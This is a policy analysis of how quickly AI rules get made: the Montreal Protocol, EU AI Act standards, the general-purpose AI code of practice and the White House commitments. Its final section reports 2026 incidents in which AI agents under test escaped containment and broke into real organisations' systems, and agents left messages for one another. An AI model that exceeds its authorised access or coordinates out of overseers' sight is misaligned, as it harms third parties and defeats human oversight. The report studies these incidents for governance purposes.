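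Governments signed the Protocol before scientists had agreed on what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, so the point about scientific agreement is weaker than it looks. They started with a moderate rule and a procedure for tightening it as evidence came in. Disagreement about the dangers of AI is therefore not a good reason to put off a first agreement, though it may be a reason to build in expert panels.

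A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, much as a small group of companies now trains the most capable AI models. The similarity is only partial, because making CFCs required a factory, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits part of the Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope, and warns that adding broader AI topics to international talks would bring in many more technology companies and disputes such as those over social media. It also acknowledges that a narrow focus could divide the field artificially.

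A bigger difference between CFCs and frontier AI is the availability of substitutes. DeSombre explains that American companies, including the CFC maker DuPont, came to support an international treaty because they expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. Some could also expect to sell CFC substitutes. An AI developer has no comparable product to sell in place of a more capable model. It might still welcome a rule that made its rivals adopt safeguards it already used, so the analogy works better for required safeguards than for limits on capability.

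Measurement may be the hardest part to copy for AI. Governments could tighten the CFC rule by changing one percentage because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it. The computing power a company uses to train a model can also be measured, but it is a much rougher guide to the model's danger. Air samples cannot reveal what a company has trained, so inspectors would need access to the company or its data centres.

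An adjustment takes at least fourteen months to go from proposal to binding rule, because it requires six months' notice before the meeting and takes effect eight to ten months afterward. A proposal that just misses a meeting takes longer. This pace was fast enough for a chemical that industry had used for decades, but AI developers replace their leading models in less than fourteen months. An AI agreement could shorten both the notice period and the wait after the meeting, though the experts would also need to finish their assessment sooner.

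The Protocol's fast route also covers only the chemicals on its list. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes HFCs as the safer technology that replaced CFCs. They were safer for the ozone layer, but because they warm the climate, governments had to negotiate again for seven years. If an AI agreement listed particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, a new kind of danger would likewise fall outside it.

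## Technical standards for the EU AI Act

The parties to the Montreal Protocol need about fourteen months to tighten an existing rule. Writing new rules for the EU AI Act has taken much longer. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of technical standards by April 2025. The first one took legal effect in October 2026, after the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to help companies meet.

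The standards cover what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. They do not cover general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested standards for those models and pointed companies to a code of practice instead. The case shows how a formal consensus process works under a legal deadline, but it is only indirect evidence about frontier AI.

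### What a harmonised standard does

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as meeting the part of the law the standard covers. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but Adam Leon Smith, an AI standards specialist, points out that they must then find another way to show they comply, which is more complex and expensive.

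The European Commission described how the standards are made in February 2026, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. Experts join through a national body and write drafts in working groups. When a group agrees on a draft, the national bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the public enquiry, and vote on it. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies then decide on the final text in a formal vote. Finally, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which is when the presumption of conformity begins.

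The committee is fairly open to experts, but they can only argue against a clause they dislike, because the national bodies do the voting. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and neither vote nor help draft. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard it finds inadequate. It can also write its own "common specifications", the closest thing to a fallback rule if the committee fails. But in its reply, the Commission said it had no plans to write them and would reconsider only if the finished standards fell short.

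### A year after everyone agreed

In spring 2025 CEN and CENELEC acknowledged that the work would run into 2026 because the standards had to reflect the state of the art and win consensus, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The Commission updated its request that June. According to the Parliament's research service, the new deadline was August 2025, and the standards bodies missed that too. But the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the committee's secretariat, gives it as August 2026. By August 2026, CEN and CENELEC had adopted only one standard.

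That standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, including its documentation and its control of a product over its whole life. The dates of its last stages come from ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a European trade union body publishes for the committee, from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a stage record, and from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert:

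| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Working group agrees on the draft | October 14, 2025 | |
| Public enquiry closes | January 22, 2026 | 100 |
| Formal approval | June 11, 2026 | 140 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | July 12, 2026 | 31 |
| Commission's reference takes effect | October 14, 2026 | 94 |

The working group agreed on the draft unanimously after about 29 months, but the standard took exactly another year to gain legal force. Bargaining among the experts therefore explains only part of the delay. The rest came from consultation, approval and review, which would take time even if the experts agreed immediately.

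The other standards were further behind. In November 2025, the groups working on datasets and on bias hoped to have working drafts in December, eight months after the first deadline for finished standards. In October 2026, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

### A smaller group and one vote fewer

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the committee, met on October 14–16, 2025 and adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the two main measures. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, if a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal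 vote.

ETUC's newsletter reported that some working group members raised concerns and that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to address them. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts over working methods and participation rules. He saw a conflict between meeting the legal deadline and making standards that were technically sound and had broad support. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, unions, small firms and environmental groups, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

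The formal vote gives force to the comments national bodies make when they first vote on a draft, at the enquiry. Normally, a national body that supports a draft on condition that one clause changes can vote against the final text if the clause stays. Under the exceptional measures, which skip the formal vote, the committee would deal with that comment in the next version, and companies could use the first version in the meantime.

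The drafting group resembles the small coalitions that did well in Scharpf and Mohr's simulations, but outsiders in those simulations could still refuse. The October measures saved time partly by reducing the opportunities to refuse, so the resulting standards would rest on a weaker consensus than the ordinary procedure requires.

It is too early to say whether the measures worked. The drafting group was not responsible for EN 18286, because the working group had agreed on the text by the day the boards' meeting began.

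### The law waits for the standards

The AI Act had its own strong fallback. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, whether or not the standards were ready. Without a standard to follow, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply, so they had a good reason to want the standards on time.

The EU dropped the fallback. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament adopted its position on the AI part on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, followed on June 29, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Official Journal published the law, dated July 8, on July 24, nine days before the old deadline.

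| High-risk AI | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) state that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a fair reason for the postponement, because without standards or working authorities, careful companies would have spent heavily on guesses about what the law required. But people whom hiring or policing software might treat unfairly must wait another sixteen months for the law's protection. Companies that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to meet duties that will not apply until more than a year after the standard took effect.

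The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the later dates only give the EU more time. She thinks the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which the delay does not change.

The postponement also weakened the pressure on any future committee to finish on time. Stopping the Montreal Protocol's original fallback would have taken a two-thirds majority, but an ordinary EU law was enough to move the AI Act's dates. Companies that want to avoid the duties have now seen that late standards can delay them. There is no evidence that anyone on the committee stalled to win a postponement, and the drafts were late before the Commission proposed one.

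The EU's legislators, by contrast, took only 231 days to get from the Commission's proposal to a signed law. The law also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, subject to conditions about what the provider intended or could have foreseen. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. So the EU moved faster on a newly prominent harm through votes in Parliament and the Council than it did on most high-risk duties through the standards committee. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards committee, because prohibiting a recognisable product is easier than specifying how a company should test a hiring system for bias.

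### Why it took so long

The timetable was unrealistic from the start. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the final text of the Act did not appear until July 2024, so for fourteen months the experts were writing standards for a law that was still changing. Their first deadline was April 2025. EN 18286 took 271 days to go from an agreed draft to adoption. At that pace, the committee would have needed agreed drafts of every standard within about three weeks of the Act's publication to meet that deadline.

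The subject was also new. Smith notes that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art. An international standard on AI management already existed, but the Commission judged it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its purpose differed from the Act's. Harmonised standards had mostly dealt with product safety, but these also had to address fundamental rights, which the European Commission (2025) acknowledged might appear to be a new challenge. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together.

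Smith calls the standards committee, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, the largest and most inclusive anyone in the field had seen. The secretariat told national governments that including so many views took time and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. By contrast, the Danish wage agreement of March 2020 needed the consent of three experienced negotiating parties.

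It is hard to say how much this breadth contributed to the delay, because no smaller committee wrote the same standards for comparison. Smith's examples from other industries suggest that delays can happen without a large membership. The revision of a European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade, and manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for some cybersecurity duties until 2025. He chose these cases because they ran late, so they don't show how common such delays are, but they suggest that the standards system can be slow even in a mature industry with well-understood products.

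A more suspicious explanation is that companies dominated the committee and had little interest in working quickly. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and only 9 percent from civil society, according to Euronews (2025). Almost a quarter of the business members represented American companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. The Commission instead cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

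The two counts may differ because they use different categories. A self-employed consultant could count as business in one and as independent in the other. Neither count shows who shaped the texts or whether business members slowed them down. Companies also had reasons to want the standards, which would make compliance cheaper. The Commission argues that the work requires technical knowledge found mainly in industry, and that companies will be the standards' main users. Those are good reasons to include companies, but they don't determine how much influence other groups should have when the work involves interpreting fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023) warned in *Inclusive AI governance*, before the Commission made its request, that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy for that task.

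### The Ombudsman and the cost of a seat

Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument about who dominated the committee, because its rules keep much of the evidence private. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to outsiders, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. The Commission could see only which national body had appointed each expert. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked it for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, the Commission replied that it did not have them.

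The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Her letter of April 30, 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), called the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue because harmonised standards become part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, so earlier papers need not be public. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

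Anjinho closed the inquiry on November 25 without finding maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, she made public her request that the Commission press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is a suggestion, and the standards bodies are private organisations with their own rules.

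Openness would not remove the cost of taking part. The EU subsidises four organisations that represent consumers, small businesses, trade unions and environmental groups in standard-setting of all kinds. Their grants total about 4.2 million euros a year on average, from 366,000 for the trade unions to 1.65 million for small businesses. The Commission says EU funding covers most of their costs, but also reports that they still struggle with the length and expense of the process. The subsidy has clearly helped, since the small-business body chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286 and the consumer body has experts in every group. But the environmental organisation mostly just follows the AI work, although its grant is more than twice the trade unions', so money isn't the only constraint.

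Delay makes participation more expensive, and a large company can assign an employee to the committee for several years more easily than a small charity can. The October 2025 measures probably added to this advantage, because only experts who were already active could join the drafting group.

### If frontier models needed a standard

If the Commission requested a standard on general-purpose models in December 2026, and the work took as long as it did for the first high-risk standard, the new standard would take legal effect in spring 2030. The work might well go faster, since the Act is now final and the committee has more experience. A request for one narrow standard would also be easier to meet than a request covering ten subjects. But unless CEN, CENELEC and the Commission shortened the formal stages, even a draft that everyone accepted would need about a year.

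Work on new subjects also needs the same experts as the unfinished standards. Two weeks before the October 2025 measures, the technical boards stopped registering new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through their enquiries. The boards could make an exception for frontier AI, but someone would still have to write the text. In autumn 2025, the separate international committee on AI standards was only planning to add the vocabulary of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to its basic standards. Within a year, agents had broken into real companies' computer systems.

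## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

While the standards committee worked on high-risk AI, thirteen independent experts wrote a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, including frontier AI. They finished it in a little over nine months, after taking comments from about a thousand companies, campaign groups, academics and government representatives. The code is the closest existing test of a multistakeholder process for frontier AI, although the participants did not have to reach consensus and companies did not have to accept it.

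The AI Act gives few details of how developers should meet its requirements for general-purpose models, so the hard bargaining moved to the code. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* recounts that legislators added the rules on these models at the last minute, when member states had little time to reach a consensus, and settled for a bare minimum. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 55, developers of the strongest models, those classed as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

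### Nine months and three drafts

| Date | Days since the kick-off | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2024 | 0 | Kick-off meeting with nearly 1,000 participants |
| November 14, 2024 | 45 | First draft |
| December 19, 2024 | 80 | Second draft |
| March 11, 2025 | 162 | Third draft |
| May 2, 2025 | 214 | The legal deadline passes without a code |
| July 10, 2025 | 283 | Final version |
| August 2, 2025 | 306 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin |
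| August 2, 2026 | 671 | The Commission can start to enforce them |

The third draft came about three weeks late and drew so many comments and criticisms that drafting paused. Consultations with AI developers followed, and the final version appeared 69 days after the deadline. That was still fast compared with the draft of EN 18286, which took standards experts about 29 months to agree on, although unlike the code's drafters, they had to reach consensus.

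Drafting the code took less than half of the 671 days between the kick-off and the first possible enforcement against new models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement would begin one year after the duties did for new models, and two years after for models already on the market. Legislators had set the one-year delay in the Act itself, so a quicker agreement among the participants would not have shortened it.

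### Who decided what went in

The current text of Article 56 of the Act gives different groups different standing in drawing up a code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may invite developers and national authorities to help draw it up, while civil society, academics, other companies and independent experts "may support the process".

The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups, covering transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Independent chairs and vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the text. The chairs of the three safety groups were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian pioneer of deep learning; and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025, safety chapter of *Code of Practice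 for General-Purpose AI Models*, title page).

Working group members could answer polls during online meetings, submit questions, fill in a questionnaire, or ask to speak. MediaLaws reports that the groups had about 300 members and that only ten, selected beforehand, could speak at each meeting. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs also held separate workshops with the developers.

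Participants in the code could argue for their positions but could not block the draft, and nobody voted on the result. By contrast, a member of an American negotiating committee can usually block its draft, and Europe's national standards bodies can vote a standard down. After the drafting, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged whether the code was adequate. The process was therefore closer to consultation than to negotiation, at least on paper.

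AI companies nevertheless had leverage that the other participants lacked, because they could refuse to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some people in the EU had come to judge the code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let the companies dilute it by threatening not to sign. A campaign group that walked out would have reduced the Commission's legitimacy somewhat, but it had no signature to withhold. In terms of the veto-player model, no company could block the text, but each could withhold its own participation, which mattered to the Commission.

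The Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025. This threat probably discouraged stalling more than refusal to sign. Once an adequate code existed, a company that declined to sign did not trigger the Commission's power to write common rules, and it still had to obey the Act with or without a code.

### Three provisions across the drafts

The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security and the final version has ten, partly because the chairs merged some of them. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows that the drafters were already simplifying the text, describing that round as mostly streamlining, clarifying and adding essential details. Having fewer commitments doesn't necessarily make the code weaker, so it helps to compare particular provisions across drafts.

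The code's drafters kept outside testing, with exceptions. Article 55 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*) requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but does not expressly require outside evaluation. The first draft of the code called for independent expert assessment in general terms. The third would require developers to obtain an outside assessment before releasing a model, unless they could show that it was sufficiently safe, and to help outside researchers examine it after release.

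The final version still requires external testing before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply when a model is demonstrably about as safe as an existing one or when a company makes reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and fails. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The second exception could matter a great deal while few organisations can test frontier models. A company that uses it must at least allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The code asks for more than the Act's wording does, but a company can sometimes release a model that no outsider has tested.

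The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among six kinds of systemic risk that every signatory would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider, a change that civil rights groups criticised. The final version names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks.

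The Act's definition of systemic risk can support either including discrimination or leaving it out. The definition covers effects on fundamental rights, which favours including it. But it also requires the risk to be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which favours leaving it out, because a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. Whatever its legal merits, the change narrowed what the code guarantees to people outside the AI industry, who could not bargain by refusing to sign.

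The third provision, in Article 56, calls for codes to contain "key performance indicators as appropriate", meaning measures of whether the commitments achieve anything. The second draft included some preliminary examples, but the final version has none. MediaLaws reports that the Commission accepted this in its opinion of August 1, 2025, because the code was at an early stage and the companies differed in capacity, and that it encouraged participants to develop indicators later. Without indicators, anyone judging compliance must rely on what each company has written about itself.

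### Complaints about access and haste

Paul Nemitz, a senior Commission official until 2025, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society made the most serious charge about access. On June 30, 2025, ten days before the code was published, they wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nearly a thousand other participants had last seen a draft in March. MediaLaws likewise objects that developers had workshops with the chairs and the AI Office, while civil society, academics and affected people had no such workshops.

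The Commission had partly addressed this in December 2024, when it promised to send minutes of the developers' workshops to all participants. Article 56 also lists developers first among those the AI Office may invite, and it would be strange to write rules for training frontier models without speaking privately to the few companies that train them. But minutes of earlier workshops do not show who asked for which change in the last four months. There was no fourth public draft, so the other participants could not object to changes made since March.

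The chairs of the safety groups defended the outcome in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. It is hard to establish whether private access weakened the text. The final version dropped the indicators and moved discrimination down the list, but the discrimination change was already in the public third draft. The final version also kept outside testing, which goes beyond the Act's express wording and directly burdens developers.

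Companies complained instead that the rules were arriving too soon. *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that businesses had attacked the EU's digital rules as too burdensome. When the code appeared, the duties were 23 days from taking effect, and the Commission had yet to publish its guidance on which developers they covered. A week earlier, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the code anyway.

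Signatories got some leniency instead of a pause. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a company did not implement everything immediately, the AI Office would not necessarily consider its commitments broken, but would assume good faith and help the company.

Participants without large staffs had at least as much reason to complain that the process was rushed. They had 27 days, over Christmas, to send written comments on the second draft and 19 days for the third. MediaLaws points out that these short deadlines favoured organisations that could assign several people to the work. Drafting the code quickly makes it look better than the technical standards, but it also made the process less inclusive. A longer timetable, however, would have left the companies with no code when the duties began.

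### Who signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and IBM. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code, as it had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final. In July its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati take the early announcement as a sign that the refusal had little to do with the code's content and was partly a way to show support for the US government, which opposed European digital regulation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

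The sign-up is good for a voluntary rule, since the 21 signatories include several of the companies with the strongest models, but it is weaker evidence of agreement. Many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter would require nothing of them. The others already faced legal duties, and signing would make it easier to prove that they comply. As with the American education committee in May 2026, companies may have signed because they supported the rule or only because the alternative looked worse.

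### What signing is worth in law

Sources disagree about whether signatories get the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. MediaLaws writes that they do, but *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, states that they don't.

The text of the Act supports the law firm. Article 53(4), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, lets developers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, sets the same rule for models with systemic risk. The code's own objectives, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

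The difference is in the burden of proof. A company that follows the code can offer its adherence only as evidence of compliance, which the Commission can still find insufficient. But the Commission has declared the code adequate and would find it awkward to penalise a company that had followed it faithfully, so the legal difference is probably smaller in practice.

Signing also has benefits that don't depend on a presumption. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep to the code instead of examining every duty from scratch. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter,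 as xAI did, loses the benefits of signing for that chapter only.

These advantages give the code a mild shadow of hierarchy, but the EU has since given up a stronger one. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. Nemitz and Oueslati had pointed to this power as the way to deal with companies that would not sign. The AI law of July 2026, on EUR-Lex, removed it. The Commission must now assess the code and publish its assessment, but it can no longer extend an adequate code to non-signatories such as Meta. Meta must still meet each of its duties under the Act.

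### Do the signatories comply?

No independent body appears to have scored the signatories against the code in 2026. The closest assessment is from November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, compared the practices of eight developers with several of the code's clauses. One clause, Measure 8.1, has signatories name somebody, such as a chief audit executive, to assure the board that the company is handling systemic risk adequately. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic's rules for a higher level of security, which provided for audits of the security programme and reports to management. These rules are narrower than Measure 8.1, which covers all systemic risks and requires assurance to the board. The institute found no public safety framework for three of the eight developers.

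This evidence covered only the first months, when the AI Office was still assuming good faith, and it included companies that had not signed. Later evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Such an account has some value because it shows what a company thinks it should be seen doing, but it can't show what the company left out.

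The AI Office now has the power to request information from providers, and it sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

More staff would not solve every problem, because compliance also depends partly on developers' own criteria, as Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Each company decides what "safe" means for its models, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires it to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Under the code, signatories set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, so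 two companies could both comply while accepting quite different levels of risk.

### The White House commitments

Before the EU code, in July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The US government set up no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

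Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and scored the 16 companies on each one. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, which they collected by hand and with an AI search tool. A company got a point if its documents were enough to show that it had kept that part of the promise.

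The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent (equivalent to four). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Results were worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17 percent, or eight of a possible 48 points, and eleven companies scored zero.

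These figures measure disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights well but kept the details secret would score zero, and such secrecy can be sensible. Some companies largely do not develop models, so they had little reason to act. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The scores also lack a baseline, so a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway. The study shows that eighteen months after the first signatures, the public could not tell whether the companies had kept their promises, not that the companies had broken half of them.

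Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, target the right companies and allow public verification. The EU code does better on the first two. Its text is much more detailed, although it has no indicators, and its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

The code's weak point is public verification. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes a requirement that companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says companies should publish summaries only when this is needed to reduce risks, and a model that counts as similarly safe to an existing one can be exempt. The full reports go to the AI Office, so the code has the official supervision that the White House commitments lacked, but outsiders wanting to repeat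 the American study would depend heavily on what companies chose to release.

### Revising the code

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate". According to the Commission's FAQ, the office will review the general-purpose AI code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. It may also propose formal updates sooner, in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, and may suggest a streamlined update procedure.

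When the code is updated, the AI Office will send existing signatories the new text, which binds them only if they sign it. They may also withdraw from the code at any time. Updates are therefore more like amendments to the Montreal Protocol, which apply only to countries that ratify them, than like its adjustments, which bind all parties. Companies would be most tempted to keep to the old text when a new danger called for much stricter rules. The Commission might then find the old code inadequate and write common rules, which Article 56 still allows. It has never tried this, so nobody knows how long it would take or whether the threat of it would persuade companies to sign.

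The code had not changed by September 2026, when the Commission's page still offered the July 2025 text and mentioned no update. Developers had replaced their leading models several times by then. The AI Office relies on interpreting the existing text instead. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce meant to ensure that companies apply the code consistently. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to read Commitment 8. The report divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and gives companies a checklist for assigning each.

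Such guidance is quicker than redrafting the code and needs no signatures, but it can only clarify existing duties. The chairs had planned for this by writing many of the safety measures in general terms, so that what counts as good practice could change with the technology. A signatory that learns of a better test for a danger is supposed to consider it without waiting for a new text. This helps with hazards that appear between revisions, provided the company recognises them and judges them serious by its own criteria.

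## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the rules available

Companies that signed the EU code are supposed to recognise new hazards and judge how serious they are, but in the summer of 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, recognised one late. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not notice for days, and the FBI became involved, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem back to May, when engineers saw unauthorised traffic but did not understand what it meant. By then, agents in separate tests had begun leaving messages for one another. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three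 cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect 20 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and California already had a law on frontier developers. In both places the rules existed and officials needed nobody's agreement to use them, so the incidents offer a fairly clean measure of how long it takes to act. Other governments and the companies had to start almost from nothing.

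### How fast the models are changing

The best measurement of how much time rule-makers have comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

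METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The effect on rulemaking is simple to work out. If progress runs at *a* times its earlier pace, a process that takes *T* months must cope with *a* × *T* months of progress as people used to measure it. Applied to processes described earlier, and to California's law, METR's range gives these figures:

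| Process | Calendar months | At 1.3 times the pace | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the EU code | 9 | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| California, from veto to new law | 12 | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 14 | 18 | 28 | 42 |
| Longest gap between reviews of the EU code | 24 | 31 | 48 | 72 |
| First AI Act standard, from request to legal force | 41 | 53 | 82 | 123 |

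The table assumes that one company's acceleration lasts and applies to the whole field, and METR's results give some reason to doubt this. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and a higher score on such tasks only loosely indicates how dangerous a model is. Outsiders can also check the estimate only partly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

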